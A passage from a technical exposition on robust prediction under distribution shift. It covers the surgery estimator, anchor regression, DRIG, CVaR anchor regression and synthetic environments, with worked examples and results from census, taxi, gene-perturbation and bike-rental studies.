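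Even when all four premises hold, the user still has to estimate f_S. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that if new inputs fall outside the range of the training data, strong assumptions about the form of the function are necessary, such as that it continues in a straight line.

### The theorem for the surgery estimator

For the surgery estimator, which predicts from P(Y | other inputs, do(M)) with M the variables whose mechanisms can change, the natural uncertainty set contains every distribution that the causal graph allows when only those mechanisms change. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues state that the estimator is min-max optimal over this set, under squared loss, if the training data identify the distribution and either of these conditions holds:

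- The distribution equals an ordinary conditional P(Y|Z) for some subset Z of the inputs.
- The distribution does not depend on the values of M.

Under the ordinary-conditional condition, the proof again uses a companion, built by replacing the mechanism of every variable in M with an independent draw from that variable's own distribution. In some graphs this replaces too many mechanisms. In the pneumonia case with intensive care recorded, it would make admission independent of asthma and so change the joint distribution of two stable inputs. If the graph has no unrecorded variables, replacing only the mechanisms of Y's unstable direct effects repairs the proof. The pneumonia graph has no such effects and all its inputs are stable, so the pointwise argument for covariate shift already gives the result.

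The other condition covers the graph W → Z → Y with W ↔ Y, in which no ordinary conditional distribution of Y is stable. Here the theorem seems too strong. Let an unrecorded variable H take the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and let Z copy a binary W 99% of the time. Let Y = 1 if H = 1 and Z = 0, or if H = 2 and Z = 1, and Y = 0 otherwise. The surgery estimator predicts 0.25 for either value of Z. But if a new environment sets W to 0 whenever H = 1 and to 1 whenever H = 2, Y equals 1 almost half the time. The estimator's MSE is then 0.31, whereas a constant prediction of 0.5 has an MSE of 0.25 in every environment.

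The theorem covers continuous variables, but adding a little noise to each variable would barely change these numbers. The proof fails at the claim that the surgery estimator has the same risk under Q and its companion, because the joint distribution of Z and Y differs between them.

Christiansen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that hidden variables affect the outcome only through an added term:

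Y = f(X) + noise,

where the hidden variables may influence both X and the noise. P(Y|X) can then change when an intervention alters X. But the error of f is just the noise, so its risk is the same under every intervention on X. If one possible intervention makes X independent of the hidden variables, no predictor has a lower risk than f in that environment. Christiansen and colleagues therefore find that a single intervention of this kind is enough to make f min-max optimal.

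The worked example fits this model with e as the hidden variable, since X2 depends on e through Y unless *a* = 0. The counterexample above does not fit, because its H changes the effect of Z on Y.

### When using all the stable information is not optimal

Subbaswamy and colleagues call the surgery estimator optimal among stable predictors because it has the lowest loss on held-out training data. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu and colleagues ask instead which stable predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. They assume that the mechanism for Y is fixed and that the graph has no unrecorded common causes.

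They first give a graphical condition under which the user should keep all the stable inputs. The condition is that if the mechanism of a direct effect of Y can change, Y has no arrow to any variable downstream of that effect. This holds exactly when the distribution with the intervention reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution, so the companion argument applies.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The original worked example meets it because nothing is downstream of X2. The extended example doesn't, because X3 = Y + X2 + m is both downstream of X2 and a direct effect of Y. But the surgery estimator (X1 + X3 − X2)/2 is still min-max optimal there if X2 can become independent of Y. Its error is (e − m)/2, so its MSE is 0.5 whatever the mechanism for X2, and no predictor does better when X2 is independent of Y.

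Liu and colleagues use a counterexample with binary variables to prove that the full stable set can fail when the condition does not hold. In a medical version of the counterexample, a disease Y affects 10% of patients. Doctors choose between a test that is right 90% of the time and one whose result is a coin flip. Their choice can depend on the disease and varies between hospitals, but the tests work the same way at every hospital.

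The surgery estimator accounts for which test each patient had, but does not treat the doctor's choice of test as evidence of disease. It predicts a disease probability of 50% after a positive result on the accurate test, 1.2% after a negative result, and 10% after the useless test. The alternative predicts 10% for everyone.

| Testing policy | MSE of surgery estimator | MSE of always predicting 10% |
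|---|---|---|
| Accurate test for everyone | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| Useless test for everyone | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Useless test for the sick, accurate test for the healthy | 0.104 | 0.090 |

Under the last policy, no sick patient gets an accurate test, so accurate tests can only produce false alarms, which the constant prediction avoids. The constant prediction is also min-max among all predictors, because no predictor can achieve an MSE below 0.09 when everyone gets the useless test. In the original theorem's terms, P(disease) is stable, and the policy of giving everyone the useless test is its companion.

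The counterexample requires doctors to choose tests almost perversely. The constant prediction reduces the MSE by 0.014 under that policy for choosing tests but raises it by 0.035 when everyone gets the accurate test. Many hospitals would reject that trade-off if they could rule out such a policy.

### Selecting a subset by its worst case

For graphs that fail the condition, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each candidate directly:

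1. Use data from several environments to learn the graph's connections and find the mechanisms that change.
2. If the graphical condition holds, keep the whole stable set.
3. Otherwise, group the subsets of stable inputs that must give the same predictor. Two subsets belong together if the inputs they share make the rest of each subset irrelevant to Y, once the unstable variables are held fixed by intervention.
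4. For one subset in each group, train a neural network to set the unstable variables so as to maximise the predictor's loss.
5. Keep the subset whose maximum loss is lowest.

The network in step 4 only has to cover deterministic mechanisms, which assign one value to the unstable variables for each value of their causes. This is for the same reason that the worst mixture of groups is a single group. The policy that assigned tests entirely by disease status was an example of a deterministic mechanism.

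In a graph learned from brain data, grouping about 34 million subsets into 25,307 groups reduced the estimated search time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The reduction is largest when most variables lie on a few chains, but the number of groups can still grow exponentially in densely connected graphs.

The method also needs every unstable mechanism to differ between at least two training environments. If doctors in all the training hospitals chose tests the same way, the method would treat their policy as fixed. The method compares only stable predictors, so it may miss an unstable predictor with a lower worst-case risk when the possible shifts are limited.

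In simulations with 10 training and 10 test environments, the method and the surgery estimator both had a highest test MSE of 0.926 when the condition held. When it failed, their highest test MSEs were 1.079 and 1.101, respectively, a difference smaller than the variation between repetitions. The method was more clearly useful for ranking subsets. Subsets with a higher estimated worst case tended to have a higher maximum test error, while ranking by held-out training loss tended to put them in the opposite order.

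### How the uncertainty set decides

The min-max criterion is an objective, while stability is a property of a conditional distribution, so neither implies the other.

The min-max predictor is the stable predictor when U contains a distribution that is the worst case for the stable predictor and on which no other predictor does better, because no predictor can then have a lower worst-case risk. If U contains every mixture of its members and standard regularity conditions hold, a stable predictor is min-max only if such a distribution exists.

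For the worked example, the choice of U leads to the following results.

| Uncertainty set | Is P(Y\|X1) fixed? | Is *a* = 0 included? | Min-max predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* from −1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | X1 |
| *a* from 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | No | 0.8X1 + 0.4X2 |
| *a* from 0.5 upwards, without limit | Yes | No | X1, among linear predictors only |
| KL ball of radius 4 around *a* = 1 | No | Yes | (X1 + X2)/2, among linear predictors |
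| Every distribution with the same P(Y) | No | Yes | Always 0 |

All five sets contain the training environment with *a* = 1, so data from that environment alone cannot determine which set is right.

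## Robustness to causal shifts of limited size

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) limits both the size of a shift and its source. Its uncertainty set contains the joint distributions that a linear structural model can produce when an outside variable moves the system more strongly than it did in training, up to a chosen multiple. A divergence ball limits only the size of the shift, while the companion argument in the previous section restricts which mechanisms can change but lets them change a great deal.

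### The anchor regression objective

The outside variable A is the *anchor variable*. It might record the hospital, the date or the laboratory batch. It may affect the inputs, the outcome and hidden variables, but none of them may affect it. The user needs A only for training.

Suppose all variables have mean zero, and let r = Y − bᵀX be the error of a linear predictor. The *projection* P_A r is the linear function of A that comes closest to r in mean squared error. In other words, it is the part of the error that a regression on A would explain. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

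E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

If A marks environments, P_A r is the average error in each environment. The first term is then the average variance of the errors within environments, and the second is γ times the average, over environments, of the squared mean error.

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0 it ignores all variation that A explains. As γ grows toward infinity, the error becomes uncorrelated with A, as in two-stage least squares, the usual method for instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only through the inputs. If the anchors meet this condition and move the inputs in enough different directions, the estimated coefficients approach the causal coefficients. The robustness guarantee does not require the anchors to be instrumental variables.

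To fit the model, the user replaces each variable Z with Z + (√γ − 1)P_A Z and runs least squares on the result.

### Why the penalised loss is a worst-case risk

Let W collect X, Y and the hidden variables H. The structural model is

W = BW + ε + MA,

where B holds the effects of these variables on one another, M holds the effects of the anchors, and ε is noise with mean zero, independent of A.

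1. Solving for W gives W = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + MA). The error r is a weighted sum of X and Y, so r = wᵀ(ε + MA) for some vector w that depends on b.
2. The projection of r onto A is wᵀMA, which leaves wᵀε.
3. In a new environment, a shift δ that is independent of ε takes the place of MA. The cross term vanishes, so the MSE is E[(wᵀε)²] + E[(wᵀδ)²].
4. The adversary may choose any δ for which E[(uᵀδ)²] ≤ γ E[(uᵀMA)²] for every vector u. The second term is then at most γ E[(wᵀMA)²], and the shift δ = √γ·MA attains this value.

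Together these steps give

sup over δ of E_δ[r²] = E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²],

which is the anchor regression objective. So γ limits the squared size of the shift, relative to training, and M determines its direction.

### An example with a hidden cause

Let A, H, e and v be independent with mean zero and variance 1, and let

X = A + H + e,  Y = X + 2H + v,

where H is hidden. The causal coefficient of X is 1. The error of the predictor bX is

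r = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)e + v,

so P_A r = (1 − b)A, and the objective is (1 + γ)(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1. It is smallest at

b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

The coefficient is 1.67 for least squares and 1.17 at γ = 10, and it approaches the causal value as γ grows. The table shows the MSE when the variance of A changes.

| Variance of A | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 10 | Causal coefficient |
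|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 3.67 | 4.42 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.67 | 4.67 | 5 |
| 22 | 13.00 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 30 | 16.56 | 5.22 | 5 |

Anchor regression at γ = 10 beats least squares once the variance exceeds 2.8, and it beats the causal coefficient until the variance reaches 22. In general, the causal coefficient does better only above a variance of 2γ + 2, about twice the limit the user chose. If the shifts can be arbitrarily large, the causal coefficient is the min-max choice.

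Neither P(Y) nor P(Y|X) is stable in this example. The best coefficient for X falls as the variance of A rises, because H then accounts for less of the variation in X. The methods that search for a stable conditional distribution would find none, although a predictor with constant risk exists.

If the user also knows A at prediction time, it is better to predict Y with the mean of P(Y|X,A). With normal variables, this distribution is stable, and its mean, 2X − A, has an MSE of 3 whatever the variance of A. Anchor regression is for cases where A is unknown at prediction time, or where A is a label, such as the hospital, and the new hospital has no training rows.

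### Shifts in other directions

The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchors moved the training data. If the variance of H in the example rises to 10 while that of A stays at 1, the MSE is 19.7 for least squares, 34.7 for anchor regression at γ = 10, and 41 for the causal coefficient. Protecting against shifts in A makes the predictor more vulnerable to shifts in H, because the predictor gives up information that X carries about H.

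Anchor regression adapts to shifts in the hidden variable if the anchor acts on that variable in training. Let H = A + h, X = H + e and Y = X + 2H + v, again with unit variances. The anchor now moves Y three times as far as X, so the coefficient rises from 2.33 for least squares towards 3 as γ grows. When the anchor variance is 10 at test time, anchor regression with γ = 10 has an MSE of 4.67, against 7.67 for least squares and 45 for the causal coefficient of 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar simulation, in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares for every size of shift in H. A causal coefficient is robust to interventions on the inputs, but its definition does not guarantee robustness to shifts in a hidden cause.

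With several variables, the guarantee can be limited to very few directions of shift. If a single anchor moves one input by 1 and a hidden variable by 2, the guarantee covers only shifts in that ratio. More anchors can cover more directions, but including an anchor whose shifts will never recur makes the predictor needlessly conservative.

### DRIG: learning from changes in variance

When the anchor is an environment label, anchor regression learns only from differences in means. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that also uses differences in variance, *distributional robustness via invariant gradients* (DRIG). Number the environments k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with 0 as a reference, such as untreated cells. Let R_k(b) be the risk in environment k, and let ω_k be positive weights that sum to 1. DRIG minimises

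R_0(b) + γ Σ_k ω_k [R_k(b) − R_0(b)].

The method is least squares on the reference environment at γ = 0 and on the pooled data at γ = 1. Larger values of γ penalise predictors that do worse in the shifted environments than in the reference.

The worst-case identity follows in the same way as before. The linear structural equations are the same in every environment, but the outside influences on them, noise and shifts together, may differ. Let S_k be the matrix of average squares and products of these influences. The error is again a weighted sum wᵀ(outside influences), so R_k(b) = wᵀS_k w, and the DRIG objective equals

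wᵀ[S_0 + γ Σ_k ω_k (S_k − S_0)]w.

This is the highest risk over all outside influences whose own matrix is no larger, in any direction, than the matrix in square brackets.

Shen and colleagues assume that the weighted average of the S_k is at least as large in every direction as S_0, the matrix for the reference environment. Yang and colleagues describe a later version of the paper that assumes this for each S_k separately. The weaker assumption, about the average, is enough for the identity.

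To see what DRIG adds, take the first example with a hidden cause, and suppose nobody recorded A. There are two equally weighted environments, in which A has variance 1 and 4. All means are zero in both, so anchor regression with the environment label as its anchor returns pooled least squares for every γ. The risks do differ, by 3(1 − b)². With the first environment as the reference, DRIG's solution is

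b = 1 + 2/(3 + 1.5γ),

which protects against variances of A up to 1 + 1.5γ. At γ = 6 the limit is 10 and the coefficient is 1.17, exactly what anchor regression reached at γ = 10 with A observed.

Swapping the environments violates the assumption. The objective then rewards predictors that do badly in the noisier reference environment. The coefficient moves away from the causal value as γ grows, and the objective has no minimum for γ ≥ 4.

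Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG and anchor regression are the same if environments differ only in their means and the reference environment has no shift. If variances also differ, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions. Both methods allow shifts that act on the outcome or on hidden variables. An extension, DRIG-A, replaces the single number γ with a matrix, so that protection can differ by direction. It sets the matrix using a small labelled sample from the target, which makes it a form of adaptation.

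### Rare, large shifts

Anchor regression averages squared shifts over environments, so a large shift that occurs in few of them has little influence. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, replaces this average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α. For environments with weights w_k, mean errors μ_k(b) and error variances σ_k²(b), the objective is

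Σ_k w_k σ_k²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μ_k(b)²).

At α = 1 this is anchor regression. The set of shifts it covers is a union of ellipsoids, one for each way of concentrating the weights on a share α of the data. When α is no larger than the smallest environment's weight, the set becomes the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. So γ = 1 is enough to cover every training shift.

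In one of Londschien's examples, each of two inputs X_j is the sum of a shift, a hidden variable H_j and noise, and Y = H_1 + H_2 plus noise. In the common environments, which make up 90% of the data, the shift moves X_1 by 1 in either direction and the noise in Y has variance 2. In the rare environments, the shift moves X_2 by 3 and the noise in Y has variance 1. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so anchor regression treats them alike. It needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shift, but then it also guards against shifts in X_1 three times as large as any that occurred.

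| Method | MSE, common environments | MSE, rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

No value of γ brings anchor regression below 2.69 in the rare environments. The CVaR version does better in both the rare and common environments because it relies less on X_2 than on X_1. Group DRO barely differs from least squares here because it compares total risks, and the extra noise in the common environments masks the increase in risk from the rare shift.

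The same feature limits the guarantee, which bounds the risk for a given shift when the noise is at its training average. The risk may exceed this bound in an environment with the same shift and unusually large noise.

The gain from CVaR anchor regression depends on the distribution of the shifts. If they are Gaussian, or more generally elliptical, it has the same solution as anchor regression with a larger γ, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. In an environment with n rows, the squared average error overstates the true value by σ²/n on average, so the worst share may include many environments that are merely small or noisy. In three simulated settings, Londschien found that a smaller α lowered the typical risk once there were about 1,000 rows.

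A test on New York taxi fares used 6.03 million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and then 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones at a similar average error for linear models, boosted trees and a neural network. The comparison matched settings on their average error in April 2020, which a user choosing settings in July 2019 could not have known.

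### What linearity rules out

The proofs require the error to be a fixed linear function of the outside influences, and the guarantee can fail badly when it isn't. For example, let A be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X = A + e and Y = X² + v, where e and v are standard normal noise. By symmetry, anchor regression with an intercept predicts 2 for every case, whatever γ is. The average error is zero in both environments, so the penalty is zero and the objective is 7. If the model were linear, the MSE would stay at 7 under any shift in A, but here it rises to 103 at A = 3.

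The coefficients also have to stay the same across environments. In the worked example with X1 and X2, the environments differ in the coefficient *a*. If two equally weighted environments have *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5, anchor regression returns pooled least squares, 0.6X1 + 0.4X2, for every γ, because all means are zero. DRIG's objective does reflect the difference in risk between the environments, but with *a* = 0.5 as the reference, it has no minimum once γ exceeds about 6.7.

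By contrast, the noise need not have the same variance everywhere. Londschien shows that the anchor regression identity only needs ε to be uncorrelated with A, as long as the worst case uses the average noise.

All of these objectives still make sense for non-linear predictors, such as the boosted trees and the network, but the guarantees do not automatically hold. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a non-linear version of anchor regression but only conjecture that it behaves similarly.

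### Choosing γ

γ is easier to interpret than the radius of a divergence ball. A value of 10 covers shifts whose mean square is up to ten times that seen in training. The user still has to specify how much larger future shifts could be than those in training.

When X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, a probability can replace this judgement. The MSE given A varies with A, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that its q-quantile equals the anchor regression objective when γ is the q-quantile of a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. For the 95% quantile, γ is 3.84, which gives a coefficient of 1.34 in the first example with a hidden cause.

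For other distributions they recommend cross-validation. The user picks a quantile, such as 90%, keeps all rows with the same anchor value on the same side of each split, and chooses the γ that minimizes that quantile of the held-out error. They tried a range of γ values for predicting 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals from the weather, with the day as the anchor. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90% quantile of error, 10% below that of least squares. The Gaussian rule gives a γ of 2.7 for this quantile. They picked the γ of about 2 on the test days, so the 10% figure is somewhat optimistic.

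Cross-validation, like the heuristics for choosing a divergence radius, relies on the variation already in the data, so it can't be used to choose the right γ for a larger shift. Raising γ also stops helping when environments are small. Londschien shows that when each environment has n rows, sampling error limits the effective penalty to about n, however large γ is.

### Synthetic environments from one distribution

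Without an anchor or environment labels, none of these methods can start. Yang and colleagues look for a trace of the causal mechanism within a single distribution instead. They assume

Y = g_0(X) + ε,

where g_0 is the causal prediction function and ε is noise with mean zero, independent of g_0(X). Effects of the outcome may be among the inputs, as long as g_0 does not use them. The error of g_0 is ε, so its mean square is the same at every predicted value. For a predictor that uses an effect of the outcome, this often fails.

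A *synthetic environment* reweights the training rows according to their predictions. A predictor g has the same risk in all such environments exactly when its mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. To check this, it is enough to look at the rows with predictions up to a threshold s, for every s. The penalty adds up the discrepancies:

T(g) = average over s of { E[(Y − g(X))²·1(g(X) ≤ s)] − R(g)·P(g(X) ≤ s) }².

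Here R(g) is the overall risk, the indicator 1(·) is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and s follows the distribution of the predictions. Suppose four rows, sorted by prediction, have squared errors 1, 1, 3 and 3. The differences inside the braces are −0.25, −0.5, −0.25 and 0, so the penalty is 0.094. The penalty would be 0.031 if the errors were in the order 1, 3, 1, 3, and 0 if they were all equal.

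The method minimises R(g) + λT(g). This objective also equals a worst-case risk, in which an adversary reweights rows smoothly by the rank of their prediction, with a penalty for large changes. A higher λ weakens the penalty. The representation allows some negative weights; if the weights must form a probability distribution, the objective is in general only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. In both cases the reweighting leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so at a fixed λ the guarantee covers only covariate shift.

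Protection against conditional shift has to come from finding g_0 itself as λ grows. Many functions can have a penalty of zero, so Yang and colleagues add an *orthogonality condition*. Every function g with a penalty of zero must satisfy E[g(X)ε] = 0. The risk of such a function is then

E[(g_0(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ε),

which is lowest when g equals g_0. A single distribution cannot reveal whether the condition holds.

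The method fails in the worked example with X1 and X2. When all variables are jointly Gaussian, the error of least squares is independent of the inputs, so least squares has zero penalty as well as the lowest risk, and the method returns (X1 + X2)/2 for every λ. This fits the earlier finding that several causal graphs are compatible with those data.

Noise with a different distribution can break the tie. In a simulation with a similar graph and two-peaked noise, least squares had an MSE of 2.86 in training and between 8.93 and 13.86 after changes to the effect of the outcome. The new method's MSE stayed between 4.01 and 4.03, compared with 4.01 for the causal predictor. With a neural network and a non-linear mechanism, the method only partly recovered the causal function. Its highest MSE under the three shifts fell from 5.01 to 2.30 at the best λ, while the causal function's was about 1.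 The estimate was closest to g_0 at a moderate λ and moved away again at very large values.

A further simulation added an anchor that weakly shifted the variable that the outcome causes, and then changed that variable's mechanism in the test data. The worst-case MSE was 6.56 for anchor regression, 12.68 for DRIG and 4.22 for synthetic environments. The changes in the test data are outside the range of shifts that anchor regression and DRIG allow. Because the anchor changes only means, those two methods should give the same result here with unlimited data. The gap between them presumably comes from sampling error or from the values of γ tried.

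### Gene-perturbation experiments

Yang and colleagues also tested these methods on single human cells. Following a set-up by Shen and colleagues, they predicted the activity of the gene EIF1 from that of nine other genes. The training data contain 11,485 untreated cells and 1,865 cells from ten environments, in each of which researchers had suppressed one of the ten genes. In each of the 50 test environments, the suppressed gene was outside this group.

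With several environments, the synthetic-environment penalty applies within each one and can be added to the DRIG objective. The combined method guards against shifts in the structural equations through DRIG and against reweighting through the penalty. When trained on all the cells, it had the lowest worst-case MSE (0.681) and the lowest median (0.317).

To see how much the environments contribute, the researchers varied their number and drew about 5,000 cells each time. The table gives the worst-case MSE over the test environments, averaged over 20 draws.

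| Suppressed genes in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

DRIG did better than anchor regression in every row, which suggests that suppressing a gene changes more than the means. The synthetic-environment penalty achieved most of its gain without any perturbed cells and hardly improved when they were added. DRIG overtook it at five environments. At ten, the combined method led DRIG by about one standard error.

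These numbers reflect ideal tuning, because for each method the researchers reported the values of γ and λ that gave the lowest error on the test environments themselves. With untreated cells only, the best λ in all 20 draws was the largest they tried, and they have no rule for choosing λ from such data. They also chose the 50 test environments where least squares, fitted to untreated cells, did worst, so the advantage over least squares would probably be smaller on a random selection. Suppressing a gene may well change P(Y|X), which the guarantee for a fixed λ does not cover. The low error at zero environments is promising, but the robustness theorem therefore does not explain it.

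## What tests on real data show

The researchers chose difficult environments for the gene-perturbation tests. How much robust methods help elsewhere depends on which shifts occur and how large they are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this on five tabular datasets in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Three datasets come from a US census survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts longer than 30 minutes. The environments are states, cities or years.

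### Separating covariate from conditional shift

Liu and colleagues separate the loss due to covariate shift from the loss due to conditional shift with a method called DISDE. It uses a *shared distribution* S of inputs, with a density proportional to

p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities in the source and the target. S puts most of its weight on inputs that are common in both. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at x in the source and in the target. The rise in loss is then the sum of three changes:

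- from source inputs to shared inputs, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- from source outcomes to target outcomes, E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- from shared inputs to target inputs, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

The change in outcomes measures conditional shift, and the two changes in inputs measure covariate shift.

Suppose type A makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and everyone else is type B. A model errs on 10% of type A and 30% of type B in the source, and on 15% and 45% in the target, so its overall error rises from 14% to 39%. The shared distribution has equal numbers of both types, so the model's error on it is 20% at the source error rates and 30% at the target error rates. Conditional shift therefore accounts for 10 points of the 25-point rise, and covariate shift accounts for the other 15.

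The table gives results for seven pairs of environments. The drop in accuracy is for a well-tuned XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. R² measures how well a straight line fits target accuracy against source accuracy across all the models tried, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Source and target | Drop in accuracy, points | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
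| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Conditional shift dominates in five of the six natural pairs. In those five, a model's accuracy in the source poorly predicts its accuracy in the target. Liu and colleagues had to resample people by age to get a pair with a large covariate shift.

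They also examined 169 pairs, and conditional shift seems to account for most of the loss in a clear majority of them, but the exact share is unclear. Their introduction gives 80%, and a later section gives 87.2%. Both figures supposedly refer to pairs with a drop of more than eight points. However, 169 is also the total number of natural pairs in their settings, and one of those in the table has a drop of only 6.4 points, which suggests that the figures may include pairs below the threshold.

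Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these shifts. For example, local economic conditions affect income but are not in the survey data. They expect less conditional shift in images, because a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it.

A conditional shift that lowers accuracy does not always require a different classifier. If the probability of a high income at some x falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the error there rises from 10% to 40%, but "high" is still the best prediction, so no training method could avoid the increase. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure the source model's regret in the target. The regret was small for five popular comparisons between demographic groups, so those comparisons are of little use for evaluating methods for conditional shift.

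### Robust training on the same data

Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods, with 200 configurations of each method on each source-target pair. Five were DRO methods: CVaR and χ² DRO, a version of each that resists outliers, and group DRO. The DRO methods did well on the moving house, taxi ride and artificial age shift pairs and worse on the other four, and their results depended heavily on the settings. Tree ensembles were competitive on six of the seven pairs, but they lost as much accuracy between source and target as other models did, so their advantage probably comes from fitting the source better.

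The comparison was somewhat unfair to DRO. Liu and colleagues applied it to neural networks, while the methods for fairness and for unbalanced data used XGBoost. They defined the groups for group DRO by sex or hour of the day, so its uncertainty set included different proportions of men and women, for example, but not distributions that reflect Puerto Rico's economy. The 22 methods also included decorrelated weighting regression, even though it assumes that P(Y|X) never changes.

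*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, answers part of this objection. It covered eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. Model type and tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did, as in the Californian housing test of maximum-risk forests.

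Recording another variable helped far more. In the income data, Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and outcome differed between California and Puerto Rico, most of all for educated people in fields such as business, law and teaching. They guessed that language mattered and added each person's proficiency in English. XGBoost then lost 2.1 points of accuracy instead of 10.3, and all 22 methods improved. Adding the same variable made no significant difference in the comparison of California with South Dakota. As in the pneumonia case, which extra input helps depends on what differs between the environments.

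### Bike rentals by season

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested stable predictors, which take a different approach, on the hourly bicycle-rental records that Rothenhäusler and colleagues had used to try anchor regression. They trained random forests on one season and tested them on the other three. They did this for every season, with 100 random splits each.

One model predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, which the subset search from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* had selected.

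| | All inputs | Stable subset |
|---|---|---|
| Median MSE, source season | 37 | 41 |
| Mean MSE, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of MSE, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model did worse on average than the model with all inputs, even in new seasons, but its error varied much less. The gap between its highest and lowest MSE was 35, compared with 105 for the model with all inputs. Its worst case must also have been better. Its mean MSE was 58, so its lowest was at most 58 and its highest at most 93. The highest MSE with all inputs was at least 105, because the lowest can't be negative.

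The theory predicts this trade-off, but the test has two weaknesses. Subbaswamy and colleagues selected the stable inputs with held-out data from all four seasons, which a user with data from one season would not have. Part of the instability may also come from the type of model. A forest trained in winter treats a hot afternoon like the mildest hours in its training data, so it can fail in summer even if the relation between temperature and rentals never changes.

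They also studied the trade-off in a simulation with a prior over environments. A linear system contained one unstable coefficient, and its value in new environments followed a normal distribution centred on the training value. The standard deviation σ represented the user's uncertainty. For each σ, they drew 1,000 environments and compared the stable predictor with one that used all the inputs.

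The unstable predictor had lower average regret when σ was below 3.1, but higher maximum MSE at every σ. If the training value was 5, as in the other calculations for this system, the coefficient changes sign in about 5% of environments at σ = 3.1. A third predictor started from the stable inputs and added others one at a time as long as they lowered the expected MSE. Its worst case was as poor as the unstable predictor's until σ reached 3.3. A user who can defend a prior over environments may therefore prefer unstable inputs even for quite large shifts, though the maximum MSE will be higher.

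### Causal inputs in sixteen tasks

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt ran a much larger test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt described in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

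With the help of published research and a medical practitioner, they sorted the inputs of each task:

- *Causal* inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal* inputs include all of these, plus inputs with a plausible effect on the outcome or with effects in both directions.
- *Anti-causal* inputs are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

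Education, sex, marital status and former smoking counted as causal for diabetes. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

Nastl and Hardt trained many types of model on each set of inputs, tuned them on held-out data from the training environments, and tested them in new environments. Models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs did better than those with the causal inputs in every task. In seven tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the most common outcome.

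In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in new environments than models with all inputs did. They lost less only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments, although models with only anti-causal inputs sometimes did very badly there.

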